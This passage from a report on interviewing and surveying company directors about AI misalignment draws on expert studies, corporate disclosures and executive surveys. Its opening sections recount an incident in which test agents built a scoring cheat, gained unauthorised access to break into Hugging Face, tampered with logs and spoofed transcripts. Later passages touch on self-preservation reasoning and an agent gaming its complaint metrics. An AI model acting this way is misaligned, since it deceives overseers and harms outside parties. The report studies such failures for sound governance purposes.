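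*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports the outside team's finding that, within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. The agents then spent days coordinating attempts to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described agents that reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, so the evidence on capability, at least, had changed within five months.

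noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and that 700 joined the attack, so a large minority did not take part. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a reader quotes the case of one agent that declined entirely after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. A learned tendency is therefore better drawn as a probability than as a trait that a model has or lacks.

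Access and monitoring both failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company's technical report claims that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but the company has an interest in saying so, and it had chosen not to apply those guardrails there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before. On detection after the incident, noze reports that METR found 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. This supports the thin arrow from capability to detection, because a company that relies on an agent's own record of its work may be reading a false one.

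The incident also suggests three changes to the diagram.

- It needs an arrow from recognition of being tested to harmful action. The usual worry is that a system behaves well because it recognises a test. These agents did harm because of the test, since they were trying to influence how it scored them.
- Detection should count only warnings that reach someone who can stop the system and is willing to do so. OpenAI had some warnings and did not act on them.
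- Access has to mean what the company grants at the start. The agents gained more access as they went along, and the diagram has to treat that as part of the harmful action to avoid a loop.

The expert model must also include losses to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The incident was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI could still contain the agents and secure its systems.

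This is a single case, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so it is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do something similar. But it happened on real systems, which none of the studies in the October review used. It may not be isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, though it does not describe how serious they were.

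OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had emerged in May, so they could say a good deal about what the agents did that week but much less about how training had produced the tendency, which a board would most need to know before approving another round of training. In late July, before its investigation came out, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and investigate how the behaviour arose. A board committee set up under the White House accord will also have to decide what period and questions an investigation should cover each time it hires an auditor.

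### Experts do not share one model

Although radon specialists largely agreed on one physicist's diagram, AI specialists would probably not agree on this one, and recent studies help show where they would differ.

The largest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew about, from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried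 on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

For misalignment, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations. Directors could easily misread these figures. "Catastrophic" harm included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so 9% is not the chance of human extinction. The experts specialized in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasting, and some had volunteered, so the more worried ones may have been more likely to take part. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the mitigation scenario vague, so the experts may have had quite different measures in mind when they judged that the risk would fall.

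The bigger problem for building an expert model is that the experts in the study estimated how large each risk is but were not asked to diagram how it works. Two experts could both answer 9%, one believing that systems seldom learn bad tendencies and the other that companies usually catch them in time. They would give a board different advice about monitoring. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and misalignment was among the risks on which the experts disagreed more.

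Not everyone who works on AI knows the arguments about misalignment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. One question was about instrumental convergence, the idea that capable systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, an agent told to win as many contracts as possible would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could win no contracts after that. The idea is one of the main arguments for the disputed arrow from capability to tendencies. Yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but his results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

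Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Experts who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Causation could also run the other way, since people who think a risk is small have little reason to read about it. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and participants' views barely changed. One brief reading is a limited test, but the result gives little support to the idea that information alone would lead the experts to agree.

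Judging by the survey, a team that accepts all AI researchers as experts will get many who do not know the arguments they are supposed to assess, while a team that accepts only those who know them will get a lot of safety researchers, whose views are distinctive. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated (1 is strong disagreement and 5 is strong agreement), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages are rough, because safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample and most came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research. Even so, the choice of experts could easily determine which arrows appear in the diagram.

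In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where opposing arguments diverge. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and looked for premises that could not both be true. The paper was first released in December 2025, and the figures given here come from the September 2026 revision.

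Causes accounted for 40% of the underlying disagreements but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts for 26% of the disagreements but only 11% of the premises. Current facts (19%) and values (11%) accounted for smaller shares of the disagreements than of the premises. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. The language models also had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76% of all the conclusions in the study, and they may have inferred some wrongly. If the pattern is right, influence diagrams should be useful, because they can show a disagreement about causes as a disputed arrow. A conflict of values would be harder to handle, because the two sides might want different outcome nodes.

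In one of the study's pairs, for example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI would develop gradually and that people would find countermeasures as it did, as they had with earlier technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable. Much of their disagreement is about the diagram's arrow from capability to recovery.

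### Three ways to work without a settled model

A team could draw several expert models side by side. For existential risk, one model might show AI systems doing roughly what their makers design them to do, and another might show unintended tendencies emerging as systems become more capable. Each would preserve reasoning that experts hold, whereas a merged diagram might represent nobody's view. Researchers could then call a director's belief a misconception only if it contradicted both models. However, a busy board would have to learn two models, and it may adopt the more convenient one. Presenting the two as equals can also mislead the board if the evidence for one is much stronger.

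A second approach is to keep one diagram and put a range on each disputed arrow. This works best when the choice would be the same across the whole range. Suppose that specialists put the yearly chance of a seriously harmful action by a company's refund agents anywhere between 1% and 20%. The action would cost $5 million, or $1 million if monitoring caught it early. (All these figures are invented.) Monitoring would then save $4 million when the harm occurs, so at $200,000 a year it pays for itself if the chance is above

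200,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 5%.

The specialists' estimates range from below 5% to above it, so their disagreement matters to this decision. Suppose that requiring a person's approval for large refunds would save the same $4 million but cost only $20,000 a year. This rule would pay for itself at any probability above 0.5%, so the company should adopt it whichever specialist is right.

Ranges become much less useful over a long chain of arrows. If specialists differ tenfold about each of four arrows, their overall estimates can differ by a factor of ten thousand. Uuk and colleagues did not combine their eight ratings into one estimate, because there is no validated model of how the properties interact. Ranges also require experts to agree on the nodes, since an expert who believes that an important node is missing cannot express that view as a range.

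The third approach is to keep only what rival experts share. Such a model would be short, and hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion. It might include the claims that training can produce unintended behaviour, that tests miss some of it, that an agent with more access can do more harm, and that monitoring helps people catch problems. Even LeCun's optimism seems to depend on monitoring, since people can only develop countermeasures against failures they notice. But this approach would leave out whether very capable systems could prevent recovery, which may be the most important question for a company deciding whether to train a more capable one. The ecosystem researchers had a similar problem when their final model left out processes that several ecologists thought essential.

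The best approach therefore depends on the decision. Most deployers mainly make decisions about access and monitoring, where the arrows are well supported. They probably need only the parts that the rival models share, plus a range for any disputed number that a costly safeguard depends on. A developer's board deciding whether to continue training has to consider the disputed arrows, so it should see the rival models side by side, with a note of what evidence would count for or against each.

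## How interviews and surveys reveal what an audience believes

Researchers use the expert model to decide which topics an interview must cover, but they keep it out of the opening questions. *Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) advises interviewers to get people talking at length about the risk while introducing as few outside ideas and terms as possible. This takes some discipline because the interviewer already has the expert model's ideas and terms in mind.

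### From open questions to specific ones

The interview starts with a broad question that suggests almost nothing about the answer. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) reports that researchers studying beliefs about climate change in the early 1990s began with "Tell me all about the issue of climate change." The interviewer then follows up on whatever the person raised, using neutral prompts such as "can you tell me more about that?" The interviewer goes through the main parts of the expert model only after the person has nothing to add. These are usually how people come into contact with the hazard, what it does to them and how they could reduce it. Questions about what specialist terms mean also come late.

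In *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, van den Broek, Luomba and colleagues (2021) used a short but complete protocol to interview 30 fishers on the Tanzanian side of Lake Victoria. The interviewers first asked whether the fishers had seen any changes in the stock of Nile perch, and then "What are the causes of these changes in the Nile Perch stock?" Next they asked which causes mattered more, and finally "Do these drivers influence each other as well?" The answers translate directly into a diagram in which each cause is a node, its importance sets the strength of its arrow to the fish stock, and answers to the last question supply the arrows between causes. When a fisher hesitated, the interviewer could ask whether he could think of any more causes, which encouraged him without suggesting one.

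An interview with a company director about misalignment could follow the same order. These questions are invented:

1. "Tell me about the risks of using AI agents."
2. "You said an agent might 'go off script'. How would that happen?"
3. "What could a company do about it?"
4. "Suppose an agent passed all its safety tests. What would you expect it to do once it was at work?"
5. "What does the word 'misalignment' mean to you?"

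Asking the fourth question first would hint that tests can miss something. A director who had never doubted the tests might begin to, and the transcript would then record a doubt that came from the question. The interviewer can't undo this effect, so it is safer to save specific questions for later.

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, give two examples of misconceptions that early prompts would have hidden. In the climate interviews, people mentioned the ozone hole, spray cans and carbon dioxide as causes, but rarely energy use. An interviewer who had started by asking how saving energy affects the climate would have revealed the link that people were missing. The other example is about smart meters, which record a household's electricity use over short intervals so that the utility can charge more at peak hours. Interviewers asked,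 "What have you heard about smart meters?" People liked them but expected some things the meters would not do, such as showing how much electricity each appliance used. If the interviewers had explained the meters' purpose first, they would have corrected this mistake before they could discover it.

Interviewers can also accidentally teach the people they are interviewing. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise them to sound encouraging even when an answer seems wrong, and to wait when someone is searching for a word, because suggesting one puts the interviewer's vocabulary into the transcript. In their experience, specialists in the hazard find it particularly hard not to explain things, and an experienced interviewer from outside the field may do better. Interviewers can save explanations for the end. After interviews about HIV, for example, the interviewers gave adolescents the number of a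 national AIDS hotline.

Researchers can do the interviews in person or by telephone, and studies have reached conflicting results on which makes people more candid. Telephone interviewers stick to the protocol more closely, but they can't see when someone looks tired or confused. Group discussions are less suitable, because people tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share. For the same reason, a board meeting would be a poor place to find out what each director believes.

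### Coding the transcripts

Each interview takes 30 to 90 minutes, and researchers then transcribe it. Two coders independently read each transcript and mark which key concepts from the expert model the interviewee mentioned. They can add a new code for something the model lacks, especially when it points to a decision the experts had not considered. Specialists also read the transcripts and highlight possible misunderstandings.

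Coders also have to notice what people leave out. In interviews about childhood vaccination, people described immunity as protecting the vaccinated person but did not mention herd immunity, the protection a community gets when most of its members are vaccinated.

People can use an expert's terms without meaning what the expert means. In a Norwegian study of COVID-19, *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, Berg, Shortt and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people in February and March 2021 and compared their answers with an expert model based on the web pages of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Half of the participants talked about actions such as hugging, spitting and touching instead of using the institute's terms "droplet transmission", "airborne transmission" and "contact transmission". Participants also often understood these terms differently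 from the institute without realising it. For example, the institute classed hugging and kissing as contact transmission, but participants associated them with droplets. A coder who only searched for "droplet" would have credited some people with an idea they did not have. A coder could make the same mistake with a director who uses "alignment" to mean that the company's AI projects fit its business plan.

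To check that the codes do not depend on who applies them, researchers train the coders on practice interviews and measure how often they agree. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom consider 70% agreement relatively good for a complex coding scheme, and note that researchers usually correct the figure for chance. The correction can make a big difference. Suppose that two coders each mark a concept as present in 20% of the transcripts. If they did this at random, they would still agree on

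0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%

of the transcripts. If they actually agree on 84%, the corrected figure, known as Cohen's kappa, is

(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5,

so they are only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Not every study runs this check. In the Norwegian study, one researcher coded the transcripts and discussed the analysis with three colleagues, which may catch mistakes but doesn't measure how often independent coders would agree.

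If coders keep confusing two similar concepts, they can merge them into a broader one. This improves agreement between coders but loses detail. In the radon interviews, three times as many people said that radon causes cancer as said that it causes lung cancer, and a single code for "cancer" would have hidden the difference.

### Scoring one person's answers

Suppose that an expert diagram of radon has 30 concepts. A homeowner names nine concepts in the interview, and six of them are in the diagram. (The case is invented.) The homeowner has covered

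6 ÷ 30 = 20%

of the expert concepts, while

6 ÷ 9 = 67%

of the homeowner's own concepts match the diagram. Researchers need both figures, because someone who said only that radon causes lung cancer would cover 3% of the diagram with a match of 100%.

The homeowner's three unmatched concepts might be that radon comes from rotting garbage, that it causes breast cancer and that a high reading would make the house harder to sell. The first two are misconceptions. The third is a reasonable concern that may be missing from the expert model, and the researchers should consider adding it.

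Neither percentage accounts for how much each concept matters. The 24 concepts the homeowner missed may make no difference to the decision, or one of them might change it. The percentages also don't reflect what people say about a concept, so someone who mentions repairs only to call them useless still gets credit. Talkative people will tend to cover more of the diagram, even if they know no more than others. The scores are useful for comparing groups, but researchers have to go back to the transcripts to decide what to include in a message.

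In 1992, Bostrom, Fischhoff and Granger Morgan published interviews about radon that revealed beliefs a simple count of right and wrong answers would not explain. Bostrom later wrote that lay misconceptions often come from missing details or from paying too much attention to minor influences. Some people, for instance, thought that most exposure to radon comes from industrial or mining waste. Such waste can give off radon, so the belief is partly true, but someone who holds it and lives far from any mine has no obvious reason to buy a test kit.

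Misconceptions can be difficult to tell from disagreements. Bostrom gives the example of people who say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. People can feel very strong fields, so these people might seem to be disagreeing with experts about how strong the fields are. Bostrom concludes that this is probably a misconception, because people are extremely unlikely to encounter such strong fields in daily life.

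In the Norwegian interviews, many participants thought air was the main route of infection, or at least as important as the others, while the institute treated droplets as the most important route and air as a minor one. The evidence was still uncertain at the time, so it would be safer to code this as a disagreement than as a mistake. Johnson (1993), in *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, observed that experts are often most upset by public ignorance about the hazards on which their own knowledge is least certain. Researchers studying AI misalignment should expect to use the "disagreement" code often.

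### How many interviews are enough

Researchers usually stop when further interviews bring up no new beliefs, a point known as saturation. Both Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom and Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough. That is a reasonable rule for common beliefs, but rarer ones can easily slip through. If a share *p* of the audience holds a belief, the chance that *n* independent interviews all miss it is

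(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of the audience that holds the belief | Missed by 10 interviews | Missed by 20 | Missed by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |

An audience probably has many uncommon beliefs. If 10% of people hold each of ten such beliefs, 20 interviews will miss about one of the ten on average. Reaching saturation, when new interviews stop revealing new beliefs, is only modest reassurance, because five interviews in a row have a 59% chance of missing a given one of these beliefs.

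The formula also assumes that everyone who holds a belief mentions it. If only half of them do, a belief held by 10% of the audience is as hard to find as one held by 5%, and the chance that 20 interviews miss it rises from 12% to 36%. The formula also assumes that the interviews are independent. Five directors from the same board have heard the same presentations and may have picked up the same beliefs, so interviewing all five could reveal little more than interviewing one. Researchers therefore try to recruit people from varied backgrounds, even though a small sample can't represent the whole audience.

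Whether a missed belief matters depends on the audience. A leaflet for millions of homeowners may have no room for a belief that only 5% of them hold. But on a board of ten, a single director with an unusual belief might persuade the others.

### Why a survey has to follow

Interviews reveal which beliefs exist but give only a rough idea of how common each one is. The exact percentages reported from the radon interviews would all fit a sample of 24 people. In a sample that size, the 21% who named lung cancer would be five people, and the true share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%. With the same result from a random sample of 500, the range would be about 17% to 25%. Interviews also tend to undercount beliefs because people don't mention everything they think, whereas in a survey everyone answers questions about the same beliefs.

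Researchers still need interviews to know what to ask in a survey. The climate interviews, for example, showed that people thought anything good for the environment, including recycling, would help against climate change. The survey therefore asked about environmental measures that had nothing to do with the climate. People who endorsed the measures that work also tended to endorse the unrelated ones, which suggests that some correct answers came from a general sense of what is good for the environment.

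A survey can also show which beliefs are associated with people's decisions. In research on HIV, a few interviewees had misconceptions about how to use condoms. A survey then found that these misconceptions were common, even among people who otherwise knew a lot about HIV, and that people who held them were more likely to have unsafe sex. The misconceptions are therefore good candidates for a message to correct, although they may not have caused the behaviour.

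Knowledge surveys have sometimes tested facts that matter little to decisions. Johnson reviewed studies that asked the public questions such as what fuel nuclear power plants use. About half the studies found that people who knew more of these facts supported nuclear power more, and the rest found no difference or the opposite. A person could reasonably support or oppose nuclear power without knowing which fuel the plants use. Survey questions based on the expert model are less likely to test such trivia.

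### Writing the questions

Survey items should use the audience's own words, which researchers can take from the interview transcripts. An AI specialist might write "Pre-deployment evaluations are sufficient to establish alignment in deployment." A better item for directors would be "If an AI agent passes its safety tests, it will behave safely at work." Most directors could work out what the first version means, but some might misinterpret it.

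Simple words can cause problems too. Some consumer surveys avoid the word "inflation" and ask about "prices in general". According to Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, some people then think about prices they have paid themselves, especially ones that have changed a lot, such as petrol prices. Their answers vary more than answers to a question about inflation. Researchers find such problems by having a few people read a draft survey aloud and say what they are thinking as they answer.

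The survey usually lists statements for people to mark as true or false. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer this format to multiple choice because multiple-choice options are more likely to give away the answer. But people who read a false statement repeatedly may later remember it as true. Giving them the correct answers before they leave may help.

The answer scale should let people show how sure they are. With only "true" and "false" to choose from, a person who is guessing looks the same as one who knows. Suppose that 60% of directors correctly mark the statement about safety tests as false. If everyone who doesn't know guesses at random, only 20% actually know, because half of the other 80% will guess correctly:

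20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%.

Researchers can ask people how confident they are in each answer, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain). A director who is 95% sure that an AI system will behave safely because it passed a test probably needs an explanation of why tests can fail. A director who gives the right answer with 55% confidence may only need confirmation, but might give way without it when a colleague objects.

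Asking people to rate their confidence in each answer doubles the number of questions. Offering "don't know" as an answer keeps the survey shorter, but it lets people avoid stating beliefs they hold only weakly. Adding "maybe true" and "maybe false" is a compromise. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared three brochures about radon using a true-false test that let people express uncertainty.

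When experts disagree about a statement, a survey has no agreed answer to score responses against. It could ask directors whether more capable AI systems will be harder to control and report how many think so, but it should not count either answer as a mistake.

### Cards and mapping tools

Researchers can ask people to build a diagram of their beliefs instead of inferring one from what they say. One way is card sorting, which the ecologists did in the ecosystem study. Participants can see and correct the diagram, whereas interviewees usually never see the one that researchers draw from their answers.

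M-Tool is a computerised version for people who may have trouble reading. Participants hear recorded instructions explaining a fixed set of pictures, choose the ones they think are relevant, and connect them with arrows of different widths. Everyone gets the same instructions and concepts, so the interviewer has less influence and researchers don't have to decide whether two people meant the same thing by different words.

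Thirty fishers on Lake Victoria used M-Tool straight after their interviews. Van den Broek and colleagues found that the interviews and M-Tool produced diagrams with similar content, but the M-Tool diagrams were more complex. In a second study with 185 fishers, those with more education tended to make more complex diagrams, as earlier research would predict.

The similar content is encouraging, but the extra complexity is hard to interpret. The pictures may have reminded fishers of causes they already believed in, or suggested causes they would never have thought of. The interview always came first so that the fishers couldn't repeat ideas from M-Tool in it, but this also gave them time to think about the subject before they drew anything. The interviews lasted only about nine minutes on average, and a full mental models interview might have brought out more.

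M-Tool also can't reveal a belief that its designers left out. They took their 15 causes from earlier interviews with 67 people connected with the lake, and dropped another 12 that came up in fewer than three interviews, to avoid overwhelming the fishers. Mapping tools are therefore best used after open interviews, to compare larger groups of people.

### Does the interview create the model?

People may still be forming their mental model of a risk during the interview. Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, a method for simulating complex systems, wrote that a person's mental model changes "even during the flow of a single conversation" (quoted in *Mental Models Concepts*). Someone who has never thought about radon may make up a theory to be helpful, and the researcher may then report it as a belief the person already had.

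Starting with open questions makes the interviewer less likely to suggest a theory, but people may still improvise one. A survey of people who were not interviewed is a better check, because an idea that one person made up on the spot should not be widespread. But the survey can also suggest ideas to people. Someone who has never wondered whether radon comes from garbage may mark the statement as true because it sounds plausible. The confidence scale helps identify such answers, because they should cluster near 50%.

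Behaviour outside the study gives stronger evidence than answers given within it. In the HIV research, people with misconceptions about condoms were more likely to have unsafe sex, and the survey can hardly have created a habit they already had. Johnson wrote in 1993 that nobody had yet explicitly tested how mental models affect risk perception. Van den Broek and colleagues cite a later study of climate change in which people's beliefs about its causes predicted the policies they preferred. If people reported both in the same sitting, this is weaker evidence than the HIV research, because they may have tried to make their answers consistent.

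An improvised model can still be useful, because people often improvise when they make real decisions. A homeowner who gets a leaflet about radon may decide what to think in a few minutes, using much the same reasoning as in an interview. This argument is weaker for a board, which may spend weeks reading papers and hearing from advisers before it votes. Researchers could interview the same directors again after a month and give most weight to the beliefs that come up both times.

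## What executives and directors appear to believe about AI misalignment

Nobody appears to have published mental models interviews with executives or directors about misalignment. Company disclosures about AI risks, surveys of executives and boards, and research on other nonexperts can give a team planning such interviews some idea of which beliefs to listen for, but all of this evidence is indirect.

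### What large companies disclose

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by the team that ran the Delphi study of 272 experts, examines what big companies say publicly about AI risks. The sample was the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value on 15 December 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected each company's latest annual report, searched its website for other documents about AI, and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. They also invited companies to correct the record, and 16 replied. This gave them 539 documents.

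They searched the documents for 165 terms and used a language model to classify whether each matching passage acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Recognising that a risk existed or was relevant counted as acknowledging it, so one sentence could be enough, even if the company described no response. On a sample of 500 passages, the model generally agreed with human coders about whether a risk was present more often than the coders agreed with one another. A person then reviewed the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

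Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. They estimated the figure for the largest 1,000 at 62%, plus or minus 8 percentage points, by counting each of the top 100 once and each company in the random sample nine times, because it represented nine companies. Most of the companies that acknowledged no risk were probably using AI, since 186 of the 200 in the study deployed it in their operations or products.

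| Risk | Largest 100 companies that acknowledged it | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 3.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |

The misalignment estimate comes from two companies in the top 100 and none in the random sample:

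(2 × 1 + 0 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%.

The true figure could be higher. If 3% of the 900 smaller companies acknowledged misalignment, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. Those 27 companies would bring the total from two to 29, which matches the upper limit of 2.9% that Saeri and colleagues report.

Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%), Alphabet and IBM, acknowledged misalignment. In a 2024 safety framework, Alphabet wrote that it might need additional protection against "systems acting adversarially against humans." An IBM guide describes agents that apply learned goals inappropriately to new situations or use deception to achieve a goal. But IBM's list of "misaligned actions" also includes using an agent for an unintended purpose, which sounds more like misuse.

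Company disclosures are weak evidence of what executives and directors believe. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk without doing anything about it. Many people, including lawyers, write annual reports, so the reports can't show what one director privately thinks. The study excluded model cards, which describe individual AI models and might be the only place a developer discusses misalignment. It also covered only listed companies, so it omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Two-thirds of the documents date from 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

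Most of the 13 developers wrote about discrimination but few mentioned misalignment, so a general reluctance to discuss AI risks cannot explain the omission. Developers may have covered discrimination because people can already sue over it. Or the executives and directors who approve these documents may not have thought much about misalignment. Only interviews could tell these explanations apart.

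### What surveys of executives and boards asked

For *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, Beasley, Branson and Pagach worked with AICPA-CIMA, an accountants' association, to survey 1,735 executives in autumn 2025. They found that 46% of organisations considered AI a top-10 risk or a major concern, rising to 69% of the 453 organisations where AI was already having a large effect on the business model. Senior management or the board focused on AI risks at 30% of all organisations and at 65% of those 453.

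These figures suggest that many executives take AI risk seriously, but they don't show which risks the executives have in mind. Beasley and colleagues give examples of risks for seven uses of AI, and most involve inaccurate or biased output, intellectual property or regulation. Even for new businesses built on digital agents, they don't mention an agent doing something its owner never intended. The examples come from the researchers, not from the executives' answers. Still, an executive who thought of AI risk in these terms could call it a top-10 risk without having considered misalignment.

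Boston Consulting Group surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors in March 2026, all from companies with revenue of at least $100 million. According to BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), 75% of the directors said they understood AI at least as well as their peers. This does not prove they were overconfident, because at least half of any group is at or above its median, and the share can be much higher if many people are about equal.

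The chief executives were less impressed. More than a third said their boards overestimated what AI could replace, and about 60% said their boards were rushing. They may be right, but a chief executive under pressure from a board has a reason to call the board impatient. BCG also claims that directors who were less confident in their knowledge were more likely to think their companies were moving too slowly. The less confident directors in its chart are those who said they were "uncertain" about their knowledge. They seem to have been about 2% of the directors, or five or six people, which is far too few to support the claim.

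Directors also see shortcomings in one another. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covered about 600 directors of US public companies and found that they regarded AI as the leading challenge to their boards' capabilities. Among the 299 who wanted to replace at least one colleague, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. Those who gave this reason were only about a fifth of all the directors surveyed, and the missing expertise may not have been in AI. Still, the results fit with BCG's if directors are more comfortable with their own knowledge than with their board's.

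In a survey commissioned by IBM, four in five executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year (Market Business News, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). The survey ran from 14 to 24 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, and covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM's definition of an incident included agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions by AI systems and security breaches. Some of these incidents may have involved misalignment, but the 80% figure doesn't show how many did, or whether the executives recognised it.

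The same survey has the only evidence found on whether executives see AI failures as the supplier's problem. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 14% would put liability on the supplier, while 54% admitted gaps in how their governance covered suppliers' AI. So most executives do not seem to think the supplier should carry the liability, but many may still pay too little attention to what the supplier provides.

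None of these figures measures what executives think could make an AI system act against its owner's wishes. BCG's published questions cover boards' understanding of AI, the pace of adoption, who is accountable and what returns to expect. In its survey, "aligned" means that chief executives and boards agree with each other. BCG and IBM sell AI-related services, so both benefit from evidence that companies need help.

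### What other nonexperts notice and miss

Research on the public gives more detail about what people think can go wrong. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 US adults, most of them in August 2025. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios, nearly all about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. Some participants read only this much and had to suggest what could go wrong. Others also read that Waso had recommended a recipe containing nuts.

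Among those who had to imagine a failure, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% described hallucination, in which a system makes up false information. Very few mentioned problems that arise earlier, such as during data collection. Li and colleagues suggest that people are most aware of failures they experience directly.

Executives may have even more trouble noticing such failures, because they often see only summaries of a system's work. In the earlier example of an agent that closes unresolved complaints, a customer would notice the problem quickly, but a director might see only a report that the agent had closed more complaints than ever.

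Participants thought of more kinds of risk after reading a scenario than when asked general questions. When Li and colleagues asked about AI's overall impact, participants who mentioned risks tended to name job losses, environmental harm or a loss of creativity and critical thinking. After reading a scenario, they also thought of financial losses and physical injury. The risks they thought of depended largely on the scenario. The nut allergy scenario made people think of bodily injury, while a trivia quiz scenario designed to show the same type of failure made them think of false beliefs.

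The participants came from an online panel and 93% of them already used generative AI, so they don't represent directors well. None of the 12 types of failure in the scenarios involved a system pursuing a goal that nobody had intended. The study is therefore more useful for designing an interview than for predicting what a director will say about misalignment.

### Beliefs to listen for

In the table below, "hypothetical" means that the belief is plausible but that no survey of executives or directors appears to have tested it.

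| Candidate belief | Evidence so far | What it could lead a board to do |
|---|---|---|
| If an AI system went wrong, we would see it in the output | Evidenced among the public, but not among executives | Rely on spot checks of the output |
| AI can replace more human work than it really can | Evidenced only by what chief executives say about their boards | Remove human approval too early |
| Misalignment is the supplier's problem | Evidenced for a minority of executives, and only for liability | Neglect its own permissions and monitoring |
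| Misalignment is the same as misuse | Hypothetical, though one IBM document mixes the two | Spend only on keeping attackers out |
| It is a bug that someone can patch | Hypothetical | Restore full access after an update |
| It requires malice or consciousness | Hypothetical | Dismiss the subject as science fiction |
| A system that passes its tests is not misaligned | Hypothetical | Refuse to pay for monitoring after release |
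| Switching the system off solves the problem | Hypothetical | Neglect early detection |
| A misaligned system is bound to cause a catastrophe | Hypothetical | Ban harmless uses, or give up on safeguards |

Several of these beliefs are partly true, which will make them harder to code as right or wrong. "Bug" is partly accurate, for example, because developers can correct some bad behaviour with more training. But a programmer can usually find the faulty code behind an ordinary bug and check that the new version works. With a learned tendency, the developer may only be able to show that the behaviour has become rarer, as in the experiment where training against cheating did not eliminate it. A director who expects a patch to fix the problem completely might restore an agent's access to payments too soon.

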